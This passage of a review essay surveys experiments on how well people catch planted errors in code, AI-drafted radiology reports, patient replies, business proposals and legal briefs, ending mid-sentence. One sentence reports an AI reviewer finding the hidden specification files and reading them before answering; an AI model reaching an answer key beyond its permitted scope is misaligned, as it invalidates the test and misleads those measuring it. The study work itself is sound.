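*Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 146 people, most of them software developers, reviewed a change to a program for managing staff holidays. The researchers didn't mention security to them. Eighty participants reviewed code that was open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into an input field and the program executes them. Of these participants, 52 (65 per cent) found the flaw. The other 66 reviewed code that failed to reject a negative quantity, which could give a user an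 unfair benefit. Only 14 of them (21 per cent) found this flaw.

Both flaws come from failing to check what the user enters, but SQL injection is a textbook example that many developers recognise on sight. It was about three times as likely to be found as the other flaw, even though "input validation error" covers both. This difference is a problem for experimenters who choose seeds by category.

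The researchers then told participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Those who had missed it could look again, and 20 more found it. That raised the share who found the flaw to 81 per cent for SQL injection and 32 per cent for the negative quantity. Sixty people never found the flaw in their code. Some of those whose code had the negative-quantity flaw mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had planted to check effort, for the vulnerability. This may be an example of satisfaction of search.

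Everyone who looked again had also received the warning, so the extra catches might have come from the second reading alone. A later experiment from the same group, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), avoids this problem. It assigned 150 participants to review a 160-line change with different instructions. The change contained two security flaws: it wrote a user's email address and unencrypted password to a log when a database query failed, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

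| Instructions | Participants | Found the logged password | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 3 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 46 per cent | 61 per cent |

Another 76 participants also received a security checklist, which made no significant difference, even when it contained only items relevant to the change. The instruction multiplied the odds of finding a flaw by eight, which Braz and colleagues describe as making developers eight times more likely to find one. The share who found the MD5 flaw roughly tripled, and the share who found the logged password rose from one person in 33 to almost half.

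This is strong evidence that the instructions can matter more than the reviewers' ability. Many of the people who missed a flaw when nobody mentioned security could presumably have found it. But about half of those who were looking for security problems still missed the logged password, and several participants said they lacked the necessary knowledge. Telling reviewers to look for one type of problem may also draw their attention away from others. The experiment could not show this because the researchers had tried to remove all other faults from the code.

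Reviewers of AI-written code may have the same habit. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes 14 sessions in which people programmed with AI assistants. Only two participants caught security problems that their instructions hadn't mentioned. One noticed that a page for updating user profiles had no access check, so anyone could pose as another user. The other asked the AI about further security concerns, and it named one the participant hadn't considered. The remaining twelve either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with flawed code. There were few sessions and the errors weren't planted, but the result fits the pattern in the planted-flaw experiments.

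*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examines whether labelling code as AI-written changes how people review it. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool and rotated the labels, so that different participants saw the same passage with and without one. Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, by up to 60 per cent where the code was more complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed.

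Khojah and colleagues told participants that nobody would assess their performance, and did not score whether they found the faults, so the extra attention may have led them to catch more faults, raise more false alarms, or neither. They cite an earlier study in which people who looked at faulty code for longer tended to find more bugs, but that could be because people look longer at a fault once they have noticed it. Scoring detection in the same design would have settled this with little extra work, since the faults were already in the files.

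### What makes a planted bug findable

Running a program helps a reviewer catch a bug only if the input triggers the bug and the reviewer knows what the answer should be. For example, the function that should convert numbers to hexadecimal but uses base 8 returns 377 instead of FF for 255, but for 5 it returns 5, which is correct in both bases.

A test stores an input and its expected answer. If the project already has a test for 255, the bug will make it fail, and any reviewer who runs the tests will learn that the program is faulty. Catching the bug then depends more on whether people run the tests than on how well they read code. Experimenters should therefore run the existing tests after planting each bug and report which bugs make them fail. They can keep such bugs if reviewers at work could also submit code that fails its tests, but should analyse them separately. Tufano and colleagues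 let developers run the programs and a set of basic tests, and avoided obvious bugs such as those that crash the program. In 2022, Braz and colleagues told participants to assume that all tests passed. This suited their flaws, because a program that uses MD5 can behave exactly as its users expect.

Tests can also identify natural errors without a person having to spot them. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues had ChatGPT attempt difficult programming-competition problems many times, and used test suites to find pairs in which one solution passed and the other failed. Contractors then had 20 minutes to decide which solution was correct, without running the code. They did worse on harder problems, and critiques from an early AI critic did not help significantly. The failing programs contained ChatGPT's own mistakes, so this design avoids the artificiality of planted bugs. However,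 a failed test doesn't show what the mistake is or where it occurs. Choosing between two programs is also easier in one respect than ordinary review, because the reviewer knows that exactly one is faulty.

Many bugs are errors only because they break a rule that isn't in the code. Zietsman (2026) ran three small experiments on this, using only AI reviewers. Each experiment used five Python functions, each with one planted bug, and each AI system reviewed every function five times. Zietsman also wrote executable specifications, which are examples of required behaviour that a computer can check automatically. One such example might be that a list of ten items, shown five to a page, must have exactly five on its last page.

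When the bugs were familiar programming mistakes, such as stopping a search one step too early, the AI model Claude found every one in every attempt. For the next five functions, which broke conventions of particular professions, its detection rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. It never detected that a function for estimating interest rates used the wrong method for the bond market, because the code correctly implemented a different method.

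For the last experiment, Zietsman used four AI systems and five new functions:

| Planted bug | Times found in 20 reviews |
|---|---|
| Wrong calculation of an electricity bill | 20 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's trading day | 17 |
| Wrong check on a ship's identification number | 15 |
| Fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft swapped | 5 |
| External cause of an injury accepted as the main diagnosis | 0 |

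In all five of its reviews of the fuel function, Claude confidently gave the swapped values as the correct rule. The executable specifications caught every bug in all three experiments, but this was almost guaranteed because Zietsman wrote them knowing what the bugs were. Specifications written without that knowledge would miss some bugs.

Zietsman tested very few bugs and chose them to support a hypothesis, so the percentages are not typical even of AI reviewers, let alone people. The experiments do show how much a result can depend on the choice of bugs. People's results probably depend on it too, since the contractors had trouble with unfamiliar libraries and some participants didn't know that MD5 was unsafe. A pilot might spot the swapped fuel reserves immediately, while an experienced programmer who knows nothing about aviation might approve them.

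Small hints in the surrounding text also matter. In Zietsman's second experiment, the comments above the functions originally stated the conventions that the code broke, so a reviewer could find the bugs by comparing the two. Zietsman had to rewrite the comments and start again. In the third, one AI system's score on the gas function fell from five out of five to two after Zietsman removed an unused line that hinted at the answer, though five attempts are too few to be sure how much the line mattered. Another system found the specification files on the computer and read them before answering. Human reviewers can also use leftover hints or open files they weren't meant to see.

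AI-written code often comes with the request that produced it, which serves as at least a rough specification. Khojah and colleagues included such a request with each labelled passage, and 14 of the 32 participants used it, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background documentation. Leaving out the request may make bugs harder to find in an experiment than at work. But code that follows a vague or mistaken request can still be wrong.

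### Short files and large changes

The code in all the experiments with people was short. McAleese and colleagues used answers to single questions, which averaged roughly 300 to 400 tokens (words or word fragments) in their training data. Files in the eye-tracking study averaged 77 lines, the changes that Braz and colleagues used had 137 to 160 lines, and the programs in the ChatGPT review experiment had 75 to 528. AI agents can now edit many files for one task, and catch rates measured on a single short file may be a poor guide to how well people review such edits.

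Part of the problem is time. The programs that Tufano and colleagues used averaged about 250 lines, and developers working from scratch took an average of 42 minutes to review one, or about six lines a minute. At that pace, a 5,000-line change would take 14 hours. Hardly anyone would spend that long, so reviewers have to choose which parts to read closely and which to skim or skip. An experiment with one short file can't measure how well they choose. The order of the files can also affect which bugs reviewers find. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Fregnan and colleagues, with 106 participants, in which people were more likely to find a bug in a file they inspected early.

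Large changes can also contain bugs that no single file reveals. Suppose an agent changes one file to store the length of a user's session in seconds, while another file still reads the number as minutes. Each file looks sensible by itself, so a reviewer has to read both to see the conflict. McAleese and colleagues did not investigate complex bugs that spread across many lines, a gap OpenAI lists among the study's limitations. An experimenter who plants a bug that spans two files needs an answer key that accepts a correct comment on either file.

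Agents often write the tests as well as the code. If an agent misunderstands what a discount should apply to, it may write a wrong calculation and a test that expects the wrong total, and the test will pass. Zietsman cites research in which tests written by language models tended to reflect the models' own errors. If an experimenter plants a bug in an agent's code but leaves its tests alone, a failing test may therefore give the reviewer an unrealistically helpful warning. To imitate the agent's misunderstanding, the experimenter would have to change the test to match the bug. The reviewer could then catch the bug only by checking the code against the original request or another independent source.

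A realistic experiment would give developers a whole change, along with the request, the tests and the rest of the program, and let them divide their time as they would at work. It would take far more reviewing time per planted bug than an experiment with short files, because each review takes longer and planting many bugs in one change would make it look unusually bad. One less time-consuming compromise is to plant the same bug in a short file and in a large change, and have different developers review each. The difference in catch rates would at least indicate how much, if at all, the existing results overstate performance on larger work.

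## Radiology reports and other clinical drafts

A radiologist can check a report by comparing it with the image, but a widely cited experiment on mammograms shows how a computer's suggestion can distort that comparison. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard grade that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

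| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7 per cent | 19.8 per cent |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3 per cent | 24.8 per cent |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3 per cent | 45.5 per cent |

Across all 27 radiologists, that works out to choosing the correct category about 27 per cent of the time when the suggestion was wrong. This is closer to a repair rate than a catch rate, because a radiologist who rejected a wrong category but chose another wrong one still counted as incorrect. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists chose a different category about a fifth of the time, which is a high rate of false correction.

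The radiologists could see the images, so the result can't be explained by lack of access to the source. Harder images might explain some of it, since the right and wrong suggestions came with different mammograms and nobody read them unaided. The mammograms were also several years old, so no patient was waiting for the answer. The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) notes that reading times fell during the session, which could reflect practice, fatigue or growing trust in the AI.

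Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, describes a newer study that did include unaided readers. The AI missed cancer in 14 of the study's 60 mammograms. On these 14, unaided radiologists had a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) 32 per cent higher than radiologists who used the AI. This suggests that wrong advice causes radiologists to miss some cancers they would otherwise find, beyond those they miss because the images are difficult.

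Neither result means that AI makes screening worse overall. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000. Radiologists who are bad at overruling wrong suggestions can still find more cancers with AI if the AI is usually right. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments as grounds for further research, not proof of harm.

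The mammography experiment also provides only indirect evidence about drafts. The radiologists received a suggested category, so they always knew which judgement to question. A draft report contains many statements, and the reader has to find the wrong one.

### Editing a draft report

Few experiments have had radiologists edit AI-drafted reports with planted errors, and the most relevant one is small. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024), Acosta, Dogra and colleagues asked one board-certified radiologist and two radiology residents to report on 20 chest CT scans. They started some reports from a standard template describing a normal scan and others from a simulated AI draft. To make the drafts, the researchers had GPT-4 add the findings from the original human reports to the template, then plant one to three errors, such as invented or missing findings, in half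 the cases.

The median time to complete a report fell by 24 per cent, from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. The benefit varied, and one reader's average time rose from 947 to 1,015 seconds. An independent radiologist later found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per signed report among those that began as drafts and 0.38 among those that began as templates.

Those averages correspond to eight errors in 30 reports and eleven in 29. If we treat the errors as independent, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 70 per cent fewer errors with drafts to 75 per cent more. Acosta and colleagues say larger studies are needed to confirm that radiologists stay vigilant, but their conclusion that drafts may save time "without compromising diagnostic accuracy" is stronger than such a wide interval supports. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI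 company.

The paper gives no catch or repair rate, although the researchers had planted the errors and kept the signed reports. The published figures aren't enough to calculate one. About 15 of the 30 drafts contained planted errors, so the readers encountered between 15 and 45 of them. The eight remaining errors might be planted ones or the readers' own mistakes, so even if every planted error was clinically significant, the repair rate could be anywhere from about half to 100 per cent.

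The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would have made an invented tumour stand out but could not draw attention to one the draft left out. A catch rate from this experiment would have needed separate figures for invented and omitted findings.

Readers could see the scan and the available clinical information, which makes the task more realistic than most. But they worked on scans from a research collection, so their mistakes couldn't affect a patient. The software timed them, and they didn't have a hospital's usual queue of urgent cases.

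More recent studies of AI-drafted reports are larger or closer to practice, but without planted errors they can't show how well people catch flaws in the drafts. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied 11,980 assisted readings in live care. Documentation became 15.5 per cent more efficient, with no change in clinical accuracy as rated by radiologists.

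Two other studies give some reason for concern. In *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze* (2025), AI-prefilled reports improved readers' accuracy on chest X-rays, but the AI alone was more accurate than the readers were with its help. If the readers started with the same output, their edits must have made it worse on balance. The readers lacked tools they would have at work, such as zooming, and could not see earlier images. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes five radiologists who approved a growing share of AI chest X-ray reports without revision as they used the system. Planting a few errors late in the study would have helped show whether they had begun to check less carefully.

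### The set of 397 errors

In *Large language models for error detection in radiology reports*, Salam, Stüwe and colleagues (2025) built one of the better-documented sets of planted errors. Board-certified radiologists wrote 120 reports based on real ones, 30 each for X-ray, ultrasound, CT and MRI. A radiology resident then inserted errors into 100 of them. The board-certified radiologists reviewed these errors and decided by consensus which to keep, leaving 397, with two to seven in each altered report.

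The set includes typing mistakes, wrong numbers, words added to or missing from the conclusion, mismatches between the findings and the conclusion, and errors of interpretation. Three readers also checked the reports for errors that nobody had planted. One was the resident who had inserted the planted errors, and the other two had helped write the reports and vet the insertions. A reader who had not been involved might have noticed more.

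Salam and colleagues used the set to compare four language models, which found between 73 and 88 per cent of the errors. They didn't test any radiologists. The set could be reused with people, but its reports average 198 words and the altered ones contain about four errors each, or roughly one every 50 words, so a reader would soon learn to distrust every line. The researchers also gave the models a list of error types to look for, which a radiologist at work wouldn't have.

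### Proofreading without the image

Radiologists have taken similar tests, but on human-written reports. According to AuntMinnie's *ChatGPT-4 matches radiologists in flagging errors on reports*, Gertz and colleagues planted 150 errors in 100 of 200 reports. Senior radiologists found 89 per cent of the errors on average, and less senior radiologists found 80 per cent. Human readers did worse on altered head CT reports in *Large-Scale Validation of the Feasibility of GPT-4 as a Proofreading Tool* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025). They found only 33 to 69 per cent of the factual errors and took 82 to 121 seconds per report, AuntMinnie reported.

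*Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to compare types of error. Twelve radiologists read 100 Chinese emergency reports. Half of the reports contained planted errors, 64 in total and never more than two in a report. The table pools the results of the four radiologists at each level. "Attendings" are qualified radiologists less senior than the first group.

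| Planted error | Number | Seniors | Attendings | Residents | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | 18 | 88 per cent | 75 per cent | 57 per cent | 73 per cent |
| Spelling | 14 | 77 per cent | 64 per cent | 54 per cent | 65 per cent |
| Inserted or substituted words | 8 | 88 per cent | 59 per cent | 41 per cent | 63 per cent |
| Missing words | 12 | 75 per cent | 67 per cent | 44 per cent | 62 per cent |
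| Other, including wrong units and dates | 12 | 77 per cent | 65 per cent | 23 per cent | 55 per cent |
| All | 64 | 81 per cent | 68 per cent | 45 per cent | 65 per cent |

One attending's results by type add up to three fewer than the total Shen and colleagues give, so the figures in that column are approximate. With only four radiologists at each level and eight to 18 errors of each type, small differences in the table don't mean much. The gap between seniors and residents is much larger. Residents overlooked more than half the errors, including over 40 per cent of the cases where the report named the wrong side of the body.

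The radiologists were selective in their flagging, and each wrongly flagged between two and eight of the 100 reports. They took from 109 to 193 seconds per report, so the fastest spent about three hours on the task and the slowest more than five. Half the reports contained errors, and Shen and colleagues warn that rates from a test with so many errors don't represent routine practice.

The difference between the two groups of six is also unexplained. One group found 59 per cent of the errors and the other 70 per cent, although each had two seniors, two attendings and two residents. Shen and colleagues compared the first group with an AI given no examples, and the second with an AI given six example reports. If the second group also saw the examples, the examples may have helped, but that group may simply have been better at finding errors.

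Two attendings in the first group found 69 and 66 per cent of the errors, but their agreement was close to chance. If they missed errors independently, together they would have found about 89 per cent, so a second reader could be valuable even if neither reader is exceptional. However, two people reading an AI draft may trust it for the same reasons, so their misses might overlap more.

The mix of planted errors probably made the overall detection rate higher than it would be on real reports. Wrong-side errors, the easiest for these readers to catch, made up 18 of the 64 planted errors. When Shen and colleagues ran an AI checker on 800 real reports, it found 117 genuine errors, of which only six involved the wrong side and 56 were omissions, though it may have missed many others.

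### Checking a report against the image

A radiology report usually describes the findings first and then gives a short conclusion, called the impression. If an error makes the two conflict, a reader can detect it from the text alone. In one example from Shen and colleagues, the findings describe a bone fragment in the left little finger, and the impression puts it in the right. The reader would need the image to tell which is wrong.

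If a language model named the same wrong finger in both sentences, the report would still read well. Results from text-only proofreading are therefore a poor guide to how well radiologists check an AI draft.

| Error | A clue in the text | Checking against the image |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong side | Left in the findings, right in the impression | See which side shows the abnormality |
| Missed finding | The impression leaves out something in the findings | Search the scan for something the draft never mentions |
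| Invented finding | Another sentence calls the same area normal | Look at the named area and find nothing there |
| Wrong measurement | 1.2 cm in the findings, 1.2 mm in the impression | Measure it |

Checking for a missed finding takes about as much work as reading the scan without a draft, and text-only experiments can't measure this search. Salam and colleagues point out that radiologists in practice have both the report and the images. The review *Clinical AI in Radiology* describes an experiment in which AI models that could see the chest X-ray detected inserted and omitted findings better than models that had only the report.

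Even with the image, people can disagree about which errors matter. In *RadMatch* (2026), a study of how to grade radiology reports, four radiologists marked errors without knowing how many the researchers had planted. The researchers had intended every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71 per cent of the invented findings insignificant. An extra finding is often harmless, such as a small benign cyst that needs no treatment. If a reader leaves one in, an experimenter who relies on the intended severity will record a dangerous miss, even though most radiologists would consider it trivial.

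The same radiologists marked an average of 4.2 errors in reports with five to seven planted ones. They marked almost none in clean reports, so most of the errors they marked were probably planted. That implies they caught between 60 and 84 per cent of the planted errors when marking errors was their only task.

### Replies to patients

Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, came much closer to ordinary editing. In their simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts were faulty. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the faults:

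- A misspelt medicine name.
- Out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination.
- A failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- A failure to recognise diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, in a child whose illness the draft treated as a stomach bug.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 physicians missed an average of two thirds of the four faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed the faults in all four. Each fault was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only five addressed a child's ketoacidosis.

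Between seven and nine physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 13 missed each fault, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the fault in. This matters for hospitals that use edits as a sign of careful review, because those physicians improved the message in some way without making it safe.

Afterwards, 75 per cent of the 20 physicians agreed that the drafts were safe to use, and 90 per cent said they were trustworthy. Nineteen had sent at least one faulty reply, including at least 14 of the 15 who judged the drafts safe.

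Why the physicians missed so much is less clear. Biro and colleagues, quoted in Medical Economics, suggest that a mostly reliable system made them less vigilant, which is plausible because 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. They also mention automation bias and workload. But the experiment had no group writing replies without AI, so some physicians might have given outdated vaccination advice or overlooked the blood clot anyway.

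Access to the patient's record probably wasn't the main problem. Physicians could recognise the warning signs of a clot or ketoacidosis from the patient's message without opening the chart. A wrong dose or a forgotten allergy would have been a much better test of whether they used the record. Physicians may have been less careful than usual because the patients were fictitious, though knowing that researchers would examine their replies may have made them more careful. Physicians who answer messages between appointments also face interruptions that are hard to simulate.

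Despite these limits, this result is more worrying than the text-only results in radiology. The radiologists, who knew they were looking for errors, found about two thirds of them, while the physicians, who had a message to send, dealt with about a third. The errors and the professions also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the task, but the physicians' task was much more like the way people use AI drafts.

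### Notes written from a consultation

The clinician who reviews an AI-written visit note usually took part in the consultation and can check the note against memory. This is an advantage over reviewing someone else's scan or chart. Memory fades, though, and a doctor who signs ten notes at the end of the day may not remember which patient had stopped taking a tablet.

Most of the simulations reviewed in *For the record* measure the quality of the software's notes, not how many planted errors clinicians catch. They show that serious errors occur in notes even under controlled conditions, and that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft.

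The review also cites a result in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, a much larger improvement than the physicians made to the patient messages. But speech recognition errors often produce phrases that make no sense, so the result may not apply well to AI scribes, whose mistakes usually read smoothly.

Researchers can also plant errors before the AI writes anything. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026) used five scripted consultations in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. Two AI scribes turned the recordings into notes, and the researchers checked how many of the mistakes appeared in the notes. They did not test whether a clinician would notice the mistakes.

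This would be an unusually difficult test if a reviewer were added. Suppose a patient says in Spanish that she takes a tablet twice a day and the interpreter says "once". A note that reads "once a day" matches what an English-speaking doctor heard, so neither the doctor's memory nor the English part of the recording reveals the error. The doctor would have to check the prescription or ask the patient again. A catch rate for such errors would measure something quite different from a catch rate for mistakes the scribe introduced.

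To test how well doctors catch ordinary AI scribe errors, researchers could have doctors interview actors playing patients, then plant an error in each resulting note. Some doctors would edit the note straight away and others after several more consultations. They should have access to the recording and the patient's previous notes if they would have it at work. This design couldn't reproduce the real consequences of missing an error, because no one would be treated based on the note.

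### Are omissions really harder to spot?

The argument that reviewers struggle to catch omissions is convincing, but the evidence from people is weaker than it looks. *For the record* concludes from simulation studies only that omissions "may be particularly difficult to identify". The physicians who edited patient messages did about as badly on other faults as on omissions.

The proofreading results don't settle whether people miss omissions more often than other errors either. Radiologists found 62 per cent of the "missing words" that Shen and colleagues planted, close to the 65 per cent for all errors. But some of these deletions may not have been true omissions. Deleting "no" from "no fracture", one of their examples, makes the report state a fracture, which is a commission error. Salam and colleagues combined missing words with added ones, and counted them only in the impression, where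 a reader could compare them with the findings.

A fair test of whether doctors catch wrong facts more often than missing ones would use the same fact for both errors. Half the doctors would receive a discharge summary that lists the patient's penicillin allergy as trimethoprim, and the other half would receive one with no allergy listed. Both groups would have the same chart and need to make the same correction. If the true catch rates were 65 per cent for the wrong allergy and 45 per cent for the missing one, the experiment would need about 93 independent encounters with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

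The layout of the draft would also have to stay the same. If every summary had a heading for allergies, missing allergy information would leave a visible blank, and a doctor could notice it without remembering to check. Such headings would make the experiment a poor test of how doctors cope with omissions in free text, but they might be an easy way to help doctors.

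## Business, legal and scientific documents

A doctor can compare a discharge summary with the chart, but someone reading a sales email, a business proposal or a research paper often has no single document to check it against. Some of the worst flaws are also matters of judgement, such as a badly chosen measure of success. Most experiments on business documents test ways of directing readers' attention and provide less evidence about how well people catch flaws without help.

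### Warnings about new information

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) tested InkSync, a text editor in which a language model suggests changes and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. The 35 participants customised sales emails for a fictional travel agency, with GPT-4 suggesting things to do in Madagascar, Jordan or Malaysia. The researchers chose these countries because Americans were less likely to know them well.

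The software generated the errors automatically by alternating between ordinary instructions to the model and instructions to introduce subtle factual errors, so about half of the suggestions were false (an average of 3.0 out of 5.5 in one editing task and 3.1 out of 6.2 in the other). This method takes little work and controls the error rate fairly well, but participants don't all see the same errors, and there is no answer key until someone has checked the suggestions.

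In the first task, participants had no help with checking. In the second, the editor warned them whenever a suggestion added new information and offered search queries for verifying it. In the third, they audited an email from one of the earlier tasks, in a view that highlighted all the text the model contributed.

Without help, participants kept out 23.4 per cent of the false suggestions. With the warnings and search queries, they kept out 43.5 per cent. Editing with these tools followed by an audit prevented or detected 73 per cent. If the audited emails were typical, the auditors found about half of the false suggestions that had got through (29.5 of the remaining 56.5 percentage points). But the researchers chose only emails with at least five accepted suggestions, some true and some false, for the audit. Also, marking a suggestion as incorrect does not repair it.

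With verification, the share of inaccurate edits that participants accepted fell from 76.6 to 56.5 per cent, a reduction of about 26 per cent. The paper's introduction gives the reduction as 44 per cent, which seems to be the share of inaccurate edits that participants did not accept with verification.

Some of that reduction may not be due to the tools. Participants appear to have done the tasks in the same order, so by the second one they had practised and seen several false suggestions. The warnings also marked both true and false information, which could have made people accept fewer suggestions of both kinds, but Laban and colleagues' main comparison covers only the false ones.

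Participants accepted three quarters of the false suggestions, which is still surprising given that half of all suggestions were false. Lack of time may partly explain this. Checking a suggestion took an average of 44 seconds, so checking all 6.2 in the second task would have taken about four and a half of the five minutes available for editing. Participants started an average of only 2.1 checks. A writer with more time and a real customer might check more.

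### Errors outside the highlights

A tool that marks only suspected errors gives people less to check than one that marks every new fact, but they may then pay less attention to whatever it doesn't mark.

The consulting firm Accenture and MIT tested this kind of highlighting with 140 of Accenture's research professionals. Chakraborty (2024), writing as the firm's chief responsible AI officer, describes the experiment in a sponsored article, *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors*. Participants used ChatGPT's output to write two executive summaries. One group saw highlights for correct text, possible errors and omissions, another saw only those for possible errors and omissions, and the rest saw none.

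Full highlighting helped people detect errors and omissions but slowed them down. Chakraborty says highlighting only possible errors and omissions seemed to give the best balance between accuracy and speed. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, the researchers' own article in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that some added friction can increase accuracy without significantly increasing the time taken. The two accounts are compatible if this friction refers to the lighter highlighting. Chakraborty gives no catch rates, so it is hard to judge how much the highlights helped.

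Chakraborty also doesn't say whether any errors lay outside the highlighted text. Those would be the most informative, because they would show whether people were still reading the rest, while correcting a highlighted error mainly shows that someone responded to the highlight.

Suppose people catch 50 per cent of errors without the tool. With it, they catch 90 per cent of the highlighted errors but only 20 per cent of the others. If the tool highlights 70 per cent of the errors, the overall catch rate is 0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 20 = 69 per cent, clearly better than without it. If it highlights only 40 per cent, perhaps because the type of document is unfamiliar, the catch rate is 48 per cent, slightly worse than without it. In an experiment where the tool highlighted every error, the catch rate would be 90 per cent, and researchers would not see that people using the tool catch fewer of the errors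 it misses.

To measure this, an experimenter can highlight the same error in some copies and leave it unmarked in others. If the tool also marks text as correct, some of that text should contain errors, to test whether people will overrule a false reassurance. The developers who started from ChatGPT's code review commented mostly on the lines it had mentioned, which is a reason to expect that people will catch fewer of the unmarked errors.

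Accenture's participants also rated whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for, and the three groups gave similar answers. Chakraborty concludes that participants continued to overestimate their ability to spot errors, but the similar answers show only that the highlights didn't change how aware people felt. To show overconfidence, the researchers would need to compare how many errors people thought they had caught with how many they actually caught.

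### Polished drafts

The appearance of a draft may also affect how critically people read it. The Teamwork Lab, a research group at the software company Atlassian, tested this by asking 903 office workers to evaluate a colleague's proposal for reducing requests to an IT help desk. The proposal contained two deliberate flaws. It described a self-help website but had no plan for getting employees to use it (an omission error), and it measured success by visits to the site instead of by a fall in requests (a commission error).

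Each participant received one of three versions at random: plain, polished by AI, or polished by AI and labelled as an early draft. All three contained the same flaws, so the experiment tested AI as a copy editor, not as the source of the mistakes.

Readers of the polished version were 22 per cent less likely than readers of the plain one to flag the missing plan, and 15 per cent less likely to flag the wrong measure. Atlassian doesn't give the underlying catch rates, so the 22 per cent drop could be from 50 to 39 per cent, or from 10 to about 8. The drop was larger for the omission, but there was only one flaw of each kind, so the difference may not apply to omissions in general.

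People missed more flaws in the polished version even though they spent 62 per cent longer reviewing it and read it 31 per cent more slowly. Atlassian suspects that rough writing prompts people to review more carefully. Alternatively, the AI's business language may have been harder to read, in which case people might not miss more flaws in a polished draft that was clearly written.

Labelling the polished version "Early Draft" and asking for feedback removed nearly all of the effect of polish. The label and the request came together, so either might have been responsible, and the code-review experiments suggest that a request alone can make a large difference. Atlassian also says that polish had little effect on managers and people over 45, but gives no figures.

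### False citations and missing cases

Lawyers have good reason to want this kind of evidence. Williams cites a database of more than 2,293 incidents involving AI hallucinations in legal work, and research in which commercial legal research tools gave incorrect or unsupported answers 17 to 33 per cent of the time. These figures describe the tools' errors but don't measure how well people catch them.

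If Williams is right about the lack of evidence on human review, nobody has published an experiment in which lawyers or law students review AI-drafted contracts or briefs containing planted errors. The default-judgment experiment and the law questions that Recchia and colleagues used come closest, but neither involved editing an AI-drafted legal document.

The errors an experimenter could seed in a legal draft take very different amounts of work to check. Suppose an AI drafts a brief for a tenant fighting an eviction. If the brief cites a case that doesn't exist, the tenant's lawyer can discover this by searching a legal database. If the case is real but the brief misquotes it, the lawyer has to open the decision and compare the words. If the brief misstates what the court decided, the lawyer has to read the decision closely enough to understand it. All three are commission errors, and the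 citation shows the lawyer where to look.

Now suppose that an appeal court rejected the tenant's main argument last year and the brief doesn't mention the decision. The lawyer has no citation to look up, so they have to search for decisions on the same point, read them and work out which ones bind the court, which is the research that the AI was supposed to do. Such an omission would be realistic, as Williams mentions a New York judge who identified ignoring binding appellate decisions as a major problem with AI-generated filings.

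Reviewers can find some omissions without redoing the work, so Williams's claim that redoing it is the only way is a little too strong. If last year's decision discussed a case that the brief does cite, the lawyer could find the decision with a citator, a tool that lists later decisions citing a given case. A missing clause may be easier still to find if the firm has a standard template to compare the contract with. The experimenter should therefore record how a reviewer could discover each omission, because if a citator can reveal every missing case, the experiment will mostly measure whether lawyers use one.

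If the seeded error is a missing case, the answer key would have to accept other cases that establish the same point. A contract might lack a limit on liability because the client gave it up in negotiations, so participants would need to see the client's instructions. The law can also change between planting the errors and running the experiment, which could turn a seeded error into a correct statement.

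### Peer reviewers in 2008 and AI in 2026

In a large 2008 trial, 607 peer reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors inserted into scientific papers, though the papers were written by people rather than AI. *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review and publishing, reports that each of the three altered papers also contained five minor errors, and that between 418 and 522 of the *BMJ*'s reviewers read each one. The average number of major errors they found ranged from 2.58 to 3.0, or 29 to 33 per cent.

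Reviewers differed more than chance would predict. The standard deviation that goes with the average of 2.58 was 1.9. If every reviewer had the same 28.7 per cent chance of catching each error, independently of the others, it would have been

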